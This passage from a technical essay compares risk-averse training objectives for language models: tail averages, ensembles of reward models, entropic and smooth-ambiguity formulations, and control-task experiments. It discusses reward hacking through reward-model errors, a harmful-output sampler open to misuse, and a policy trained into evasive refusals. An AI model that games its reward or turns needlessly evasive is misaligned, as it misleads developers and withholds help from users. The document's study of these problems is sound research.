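The advantage depended on training long enough. With lower KL weights, the method beat ordinary training after an equal number of passes through the data, but fell far behind when ordinary training had twice as many passes. Zhao and colleagues expect that better starting models may produce too few bad outputs for the sampler to learn much from. The sampler is also dangerous because it is meant to produce the outputs that the policy should avoid, and someone could steal or misuse a sampler built on a capable language model.

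Another approach is to predict rare failures before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) bases its forecasts on the extreme quantiles of *elicitation probabilities*, the chances that individual prompts produce a given kind of behaviour. As an invented example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is about 1 in a million among 100 test prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts would produce the behaviour about once in 100 attempts.

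A developer can use such a forecast to anticipate failures that did not occur in testing. The forecast doesn't reduce those failures, and it depends on future prompts resembling the test prompts. A new kind of attack after release could make it inaccurate.

### Harms that earn high scores

All these methods depend on the reward model giving harmful outputs low scores. Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds low to avoid counting merely irrelevant text as bad, and acknowledge that this misses some undesirable outputs. Missing a harmful response with a high score is more serious, because the sampler is trained to produce low-scoring outputs.

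Suppose the reference policy gives a harmless answer that scores 1 in 98% of cases, a recognised harmful answer that scores −8 in 1%, and an unrecognised harmful answer that scores 4 in the last 1%. The table shows the optimal policies at β = 1. The second row uses a 5% tail average with the KL penalty outside the tail, for which the best threshold is 1.

| Training objective | Recognised harm | Unrecognised harm |
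|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.0001% | 17% |
| 5% tail average | Almost 0% | 1.01% |

The tail average nearly eliminates the recognised harm. It leaves the unrecognised harm about as common as before, because the tail function is flat above its threshold and gives scores of 1 and 4 the same value. Maximising average reward is much worse, raising the unrecognised harm to 17%. The tail average avoids this increase only because it doesn't favour high scores, and it gives the policy no incentive to avoid the unrecognised harm.

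Disagreement among several reward models can provide such a reason. Suppose three models score the unrecognised harmful answer 9, 5 and −2, with a mean of 4, and agree about the other two answers. Training on the minimum score reduces the harmful answer's share of outputs from 17% to about 0.05%. If all three models make the same error and score it 4, its share stays at 17%.

Reward models are more likely to disagree about rare harms because their training data may contain no examples of them. A dataset of 44,000 comparisons, about the size of the helpfulness data that Wang and colleagues used, contains 88,000 responses. If a type of harm occurs once in 100,000 responses, there is a 41% chance that the dataset contains no example of it. The score for that harm then depends on how each reward model extrapolates. One model may score a harmful response highly because it is detailed and polite,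 while another may give it a low score because it resembles requests that annotators wanted refused.

Even when a harm is common in the data, the reward models can all make the same error about it. If annotators can't tell that a recommended dose is dangerous and consistently prefer the more confident medical answer, more comparisons of the same kind will make the models agree more closely without correcting the error. For the models to disagree, at least one would have to learn from better evidence, such as labels from a pharmacist.

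## Using both kinds of caution together

A tail average doesn't guard against harmful answers with mistakenly high scores, and pessimism doesn't guard against bad answers that every reward model scores correctly. A developer who worries about both problems can combine the two methods and keep the KL penalty.

### Three combined objectives

Let r_k(y) again be the score that reward model k gives response y, now minus that model's score for a reference response. The developer can choose from at least three designs.

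| Design | Objective, before subtracting the KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Concave function of a lower bound | E_y[u(L(y))] |
| One entropic value for both risks | −(1/λ) log E_y E_k[exp(−λ r_k(y))] |
| Separate functions for the two risks | E_y[u(c(y))], where c(y) = v⁻¹(E_k[v(r_k(y))]) |

The lower bound L(y) can be any pessimistic score, such as the minimum over the ensemble. In the design with separate functions, v penalises disagreement about a response and u penalises variation between responses. The inner term c(y) is a certainty equivalent, the agreed score that is worth as much under v as the disputed ones. For example, if v(r) = −exp(−r), scores of 10, 6 and 4 are equivalent to an agreed score of 4.97, although their mean is 6.67.

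The designs overlap, and they differ in practice only in how many attitudes to risk the developer can set. When v is concave, c(y) never exceeds the mean score, so it can serve as the lower bound L(y). If u and v are the same exponential function, u cancels v⁻¹ and the objective ranks policies the same way the single entropic value does.

### One parameter for two risks

For small λ, the single entropic value is approximately the average reward minus λ/2 times the sum of the output variance and the average disagreement. Raising λ therefore makes the policy more averse to both at the same rate.

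Suppose two policies have the same average reward. The first has an output variance of 4 and an average disagreement of 1, while the second has an output variance of 1 and an average disagreement of 3. The totals are 5 and 4, so the approximation favours the second policy at every λ. A developer who fears reward hacking more than uneven answers may prefer the first. With separate exponential functions, she can set λ_out = 0.2 for output variability and λ_mod = 1 for disagreement, which gives penalties of 0.9 for the first policy and 1.6 for the second.

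*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses an exact version of the single-parameter result. Its method plans for an agent whose environment is both random and imperfectly known. The paper shows that taking one entropic value over both sources of uncertainty gives the same result as taking an entropic value over the random outcomes within each model and then another over the models, with the same λ. To prove this, let e_k be the entropic value within model k. By definition, exp(−λe_k) is the average of exp(−λr) under that model, so averaging exp(−λe_k) over the models gives the average of exp(−λr) over both sources.

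Tail averages lack this property. Suppose one reward model scores a policy's two equally likely responses 0 and 4, and another scores them 2 and 6. The worst half of all four scores averages 1. Taking the worst half within each model gives 0 and 2, and taking the worse of those gives 0.

A single tail average also has the drawback of penalising added model uncertainty least where outcomes are most variable. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) derives the average's value when both risks are normally distributed. At α = 10%, it is about 1.75 times √(σ_A² + σ_E²) below the mean, where σ_A is the standard deviation due to randomness and σ_E the one due to model uncertainty. If there is no randomness, raising σ_E from 0 to 1 lowers the average by 1.75 points. If σ_A is already 3, the same increase lowers it by only 0.28.

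### The smooth ambiguity model

Economists have a standard way to separate the two attitudes. Suppose a manager asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, and they give different probabilities. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value such a choice in two steps. They compute its expected utility under each expert's probabilities, using an ordinary utility function u. They then apply a second function φ to each expected utility and average the results, weighting each expert by how likely the manager thinks that expert is to be right:

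V = E_k[φ(E_k-outcomes[u(payoff)])].

The inner average runs over outcomes, using expert k's probabilities, and the outer average runs over experts. The curvature of u describes the manager's attitude to risk when she knows the odds, and the curvature of φ describes her attitude to ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds. If φ is linear, she is neutral about ambiguity.

The model explains how people choose between Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a bet on red pays 100, the known urn is half red, and the other is equally likely to be 25% or 75% red. With u(x) = x, the expected utility is 50 for the known urn and either 25 or 75 for the other. If φ is the square root, the known urn is worth √50, or 7.07, and the other is worth the average of 5 and 8.66, or 6.83. The numbers for black are the same, so a person with this φ prefers the known urn whichever colour she bets on.

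Klibanoff and colleagues build φ from two utility functions: u, which applies to ordinary lotteries, and v, which applies to gambles on which expert is right. They set φ = v∘u⁻¹, so φ converts an expected utility into the certain payoff with the same utility, then applies v. If φ is concave, v is more concave than u, and the manager dislikes gambling on which expert is right more than she dislikes an ordinary lottery. If φ is exponential, raising every expected utility by the same amount leaves her preferences unchanged. As her aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the model approaches the worst-case rule, under which she judges each choice by the lowest expected utility it has under any expert's view.

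One advantage of the model over the worst-case rule is that it separates beliefs from tastes. Under the worst-case rule, a larger set of plausible probabilities may mean that the manager knows less or that she is more cautious. The minimum over an ensemble is ambiguous in the same way, since it also tends to fall as the developer adds reward models.

The economist Larry Epstein criticised the smooth model in 2010 using variations on Ellsberg's experiment. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a published reply, argues that the model handles these variations naturally and that they even favour it over the worst-case rule.

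For a language model, the experts become reward models and the outcomes become responses:

V(π) = E_k[φ(E_y[u(r_k(y))])].

If u and v are exponentials with the same λ, φ is linear. The single entropic value is therefore what economists call ambiguity-neutral, because it treats disagreement between reward models as another source of ordinary risk.

The formula averages over responses before it averages over reward models, while the design with c(y) does the reverse. The table shows how this changes the certainty equivalents of the three policies from the earlier comparison of objectives. Policy A has only one response, which the reward models score differently. Policy B has two responses, and all the models score the same one higher. Policy C also has two, but which one scores higher depends on the model.

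| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entropic value, λ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Models first, then responses, λ_mod = 2 and λ_out = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Responses first, then models, λ_mod = 2 and λ_out = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The smooth ambiguity model counts policy C's spread as output variability. If the reward models' scores are instead combined for each response before averaging over responses, the spread counts as disagreement between the models, so this order suits a developer who wants to avoid individual exploits.

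### Tests on control tasks

Three groups have tested combined caution in control tasks, where an agent acts in a simulated environment.

Hau and colleagues compared their method with others that are cautious about only one source of risk. They measured performance with the entropic value-at-risk, a lower bound on the average of the worst 1% of returns. In the table, higher numbers are better.

| Risks the method is averse to | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
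|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Model uncertainty only | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| Randomness only | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Neither | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

In river-swim, model uncertainty is small but greatly affects the return, and the method averse only to randomness did poorly. In the population task, model uncertainty is large but has little effect on the return. The method averse only to model uncertainty was too conservative there and did worse than the method with no risk aversion. The method averse to both did best in every task. This is good evidence that neither kind of caution can replace the other, though the score is the quantity that the winning method maximises, and the four methods also differ in their risk measures.

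*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) allows a different level of caution for each risk. Its *composite risk* applies one risk measure to the outcomes within each model, then another across the models. The agent uses four neural networks, each trained on about a third of the data, and each predicts a whole distribution of returns for every action. The agent takes a tail average of each network's distribution, then a tail average of the four results. With equal weights and a level of 25%, the second tail average is the lowest of the four results.

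Eriksson and colleagues tested composite risk on a simulated five-lane motorway with ten other cars, over 20 runs. Agents with composite risk crashed 341 times per run on average. The same ensemble crashed 617 times with no risk aversion and 646 times with an "additive" rule, which they show is equivalent to averaging the four tail averages. The additive rule penalises randomness within each model but not disagreement between models. Caution about disagreement therefore nearly halved the crashes, while caution about randomness alone made no clear difference to this ensemble. Caution about disagreement also raised the average return from 26.6 to 27.4, because the reward penalises unsafe driving.

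The experiment has no agent that is averse only to disagreement, so it doesn't show that the combination was necessary. The formula for weighting the networks is also doubtful because, as printed, it gives more weight to networks further from the ensemble's average prediction, which is the opposite of what the text describes.

Rigter and colleagues use one tail average for both risks. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset and trains in a simulation built from an ensemble of environment models. At each simulated step, the algorithm draws several possible next states from the ensemble and continues from one of the worst. A state may be bad because of chance or because one model predicts something the others don't, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

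They also ran the method without this reweighting, and with a single model instead of an ensemble. The next table covers two tasks with random outcomes, exchanging currency before a deadline and choosing drug doses for HIV. The scores are normalised so that higher is better.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
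| No risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| Single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

In the currency task, nearly all the protection came from aversion to the random exchange rate, and the ensemble added little. This protection lowered the average return by about a fifth. In the HIV task, the full method also had the best average, but the other versions varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. On robot tasks with no randomness, where the only danger is a wrong model, removing risk aversion often made training diverge. The same penalty thus guarded against randomness in some tasks and model error in others. Rigter and colleagues suggest that future work could set a separate level of aversion for each risk, especially where the estimate of one risk is poorly calibrated.

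### From uncertain dynamics to an uncertain reward

In these control tasks, the main uncertainty is about what an action will do. A language model's next word has a known effect on the text, so the main uncertainty is about how good the finished text is. The equations for combining risks still hold, because they apply to any reward that depends on a random model and a random outcome. Several other features of the control tasks don't apply to language models.

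Hau and colleagues prove that their planner can replace its uncertain models with one average model. If one model gives an accident a probability of zero and another gives it 20%, the average model gives it 10%, and a risk-averse planner still takes the accident into account. Averaging the scores from several reward models, however, removes the spread, so scores of 6, 2 and −2 become a single score of 2. The equivalent of the planner's average model is a reward that stays random, for example because each response is scored by one reward model drawn at random. A developer who maximises the average of −exp(−λr) could in principle do this with one reward-model evaluation per response, though training would be noisier.

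The proof also assumes that a new model is drawn at every step, so a favourable error at one step may be followed by an unfavourable one. But a reward model's bias stays the same, so a model that overrates long answers will overrate them for every prompt.

The source of randomness matters even more. An exchange rate moves whatever the agent does, so a risk-averse trader acts differently from a risk-neutral one even when both know the odds exactly. A language model can avoid varying its output for a single prompt by always giving the same response. If the reward is known and there is no KL penalty, the best policy under any increasing u, however concave, is to always give the highest-scoring response. Concavity changes the optimum only because the KL penalty keeps the outputs varied, so the effect of u on a language model can't be tuned separately from β.

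The feedback also differs. The driving agent finds out when it crashes, and its models improve with experience. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the smooth ambiguity model a new foundation and studies the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. But more human comparisons can't correct mistakes that annotators fail to notice, so the weights on reward models may never settle on an accurate one.

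### Measuring disagreement before or after the transform

A developer who uses the log-sigmoid with an ensemble must choose whether to measure disagreement on the raw scores or the transformed ones. Suppose three reward models score a response 10, 6 and 4 above the reference. The variance of these scores is 6.2. After the log-sigmoid they become −0.00005, −0.0025 and −0.018, with a variance of about 0.00006, so a penalty on that variance has practically no effect. The variance shrinks this much only when the scores are well above the reference. Scores of −10, −6 and −4 still have a variance of about 6.2 after the transform.

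Klibanoff and colleagues give an example of a related effect, in which a person becomes less averse to ambiguity as her prospects improve. One bet pays 1 unit with a probability of 18%, and another pays 1 unit with a probability that is either 10% or 30%. If φ is the logarithm, the first bet is better. Adding 50 units of expected utility to both makes the second better, because the logarithm is much closer to a straight line at that level.

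The next table compares the disputed response with an agreed response, which all three models score 2. It shows how much training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the disputed response over the agreed one. A value above 1 means that training favours the disputed response.

| Reward used in training | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid of the mean | 3.5 |
| Mean of the log-sigmoids, minus half their variance | 3.3 |
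| Log-sigmoid of the minimum | 3.0 |
| Log-sigmoid of the mean minus two standard deviations | 0.64 |
| Log-sigmoid of the mean, minus half the raw standard deviation | 0.00001 |

Taking the minimum before the transform makes little difference here, because even the lowest score, 4, is on the flat part of the curve. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the score to 1.7, below every model's prediction, and training then slightly favours the response the models agree on. Subtracting the raw disagreement after the transform ensures that disagreement still matters when scores are high, but the penalty is then far larger than the remaining differences between good responses.

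Ignoring the disagreement is right if at least one of the models is roughly correct. A score of 4 means that the response beats the reference 98% of the time, and a score of 10 means that it nearly always does. Both scores indicate a good enough answer, so a developer who wants reliably good answers has no reason to penalise the difference between them.

An exploit can produce the same scores for a different reason. When a response is unlike anything in the comparison data, the models extrapolate, and their disagreement suggests that all of them may be wrong. Suppose the developer treats the true reward as normally distributed around the ensemble's mean of 6.7. If the standard deviation is also the ensemble's, 2.5, the response has a 0.4% chance of being worse than the reference. If the real errors are three times as large, the chance is 19%. The log-sigmoid of the minimum is almost zero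 in both cases.

The models' raw disagreement is therefore worth keeping even when the final reward is flat. A developer can use human ratings to measure how large the errors are at each level of disagreement, enlarge the ensemble's standard deviation to match, and apply the log-sigmoid to the resulting lower bound. This would penalise high scores that the evidence doesn't support without penalising good answers that are well understood. It would still miss an exploit that all the models score equally highly.

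Wang and colleagues add log-sigmoids from several reward models, but each of their models measures a different goal, and their formula assumes that the judgements on these goals are independent. That assumption fails for an ensemble, because its models all estimate the probability of the same event. If five models each give a response a 90% chance of beating the reference, the sum implies a probability of 59%. Dividing the sum by five corrects this. Omitting the division in effect cuts the KL weight to a fifth.

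### The price of three penalties

Each penalty removes some incentive to give a better answer. Suppose three reward models score a refusal 0 and a useful but unusual answer 5, 3 and −1. With β = 1, training on the mean multiplies the odds of the useful answer over the refusal by 10. The factor is 1.8 for the log-sigmoid of the mean, 0.37 for the minimum, and 0.54 for the log-sigmoid of the minimum. Pessimism favours the refusal because its score is predictable, while the reward models disagree about the useful answer. The log-sigmoid gives little reward for improving an answer that is already adequate. Both penalties push towards bland answers, and a large KL weight limits how far training can improve on the reference policy.

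The evasive policy that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained shows that a concave function can cause such a failure without an ensemble. That policy won most of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner, although many more ended in ties. An evaluation that counted only harmlessness wins would have missed the problem.

Tuning is another difficulty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' function has three settings of its own: the threshold, the slope below it and the curvature above it. They chose values by a grid search that maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness win rates on validation data. A developer who uses separate exponential functions also has three strengths to set, β, λ_out and λ_mod. Trying every combination of five values for each takes 125 training runs.

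The settings also depend on the reward's units. Hau and colleagues show that doubling a reward gives the same entropic value as doubling λ and then doubling the result. If a newly trained reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, a developer must halve both λ values and double β to get the same policy. Fixing a target KL divergence and the scale of the scores in advance makes runs easier to compare. The developer can then estimate a suitable λ_mod from labelled responses before training a policy, which leaves λ_out as the main setting to search.

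### Finding out which penalty is working

Wang et al. and Maura-Rivero et al. trained only one reward model per goal, so their results can't show what pessimism would add to a concave function. To measure what each contributes, a developer who uses both needs four policies: one with neither, one with only the concave function, one with only pessimism, and one with both. She should compare them at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, since either penalty can look effective just by keeping the policy close to the reference. Rigter et al. ran part of this comparison but didn't test a version averse only to model uncertainty.

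The developer can gather some of the evidence without training. They can collect pairs of responses from an already trained policy, where exploits are more common than in the original data, and ask people who did not label the training data to compare them. A strictly increasing function of the mean preserves the ranking, so any reversal must come from pessimism. Suppose the lower bound reverses 40 of 1,000 pairs, correcting 28 mistakes and introducing 12. That would suggest that disagreement carries useful information. If it instead corrected 15 and introduced 25, the penalty would make the ranking of these responses worse, however well the trained policy scored.

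The concave function needs a different check because it works by shrinking gaps between scores. The developer can group held-out responses by score and have people compare each group with the reference responses. If the human win rate stops rising at about the score where the function flattens, the flattening discards little. If people still see clear improvement above that score, the flattening loses quality, and the developer should raise the zero point.

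A placebo run can test whether pessimism helps by identifying suspect responses or just by shrinking the reward. For each prompt, the developer shuffles the disagreement values among the sampled responses before subtracting them. The average penalty stays the same, but each response's penalty no longer reflects how much the reward models disagree about it. If a policy trained this way does as well with held-out human judges as one trained on the original penalties, at the same KL divergence, the ensemble's disagreement is not what helped, and a single reward model with a retuned KL weight might work as well with less compute.
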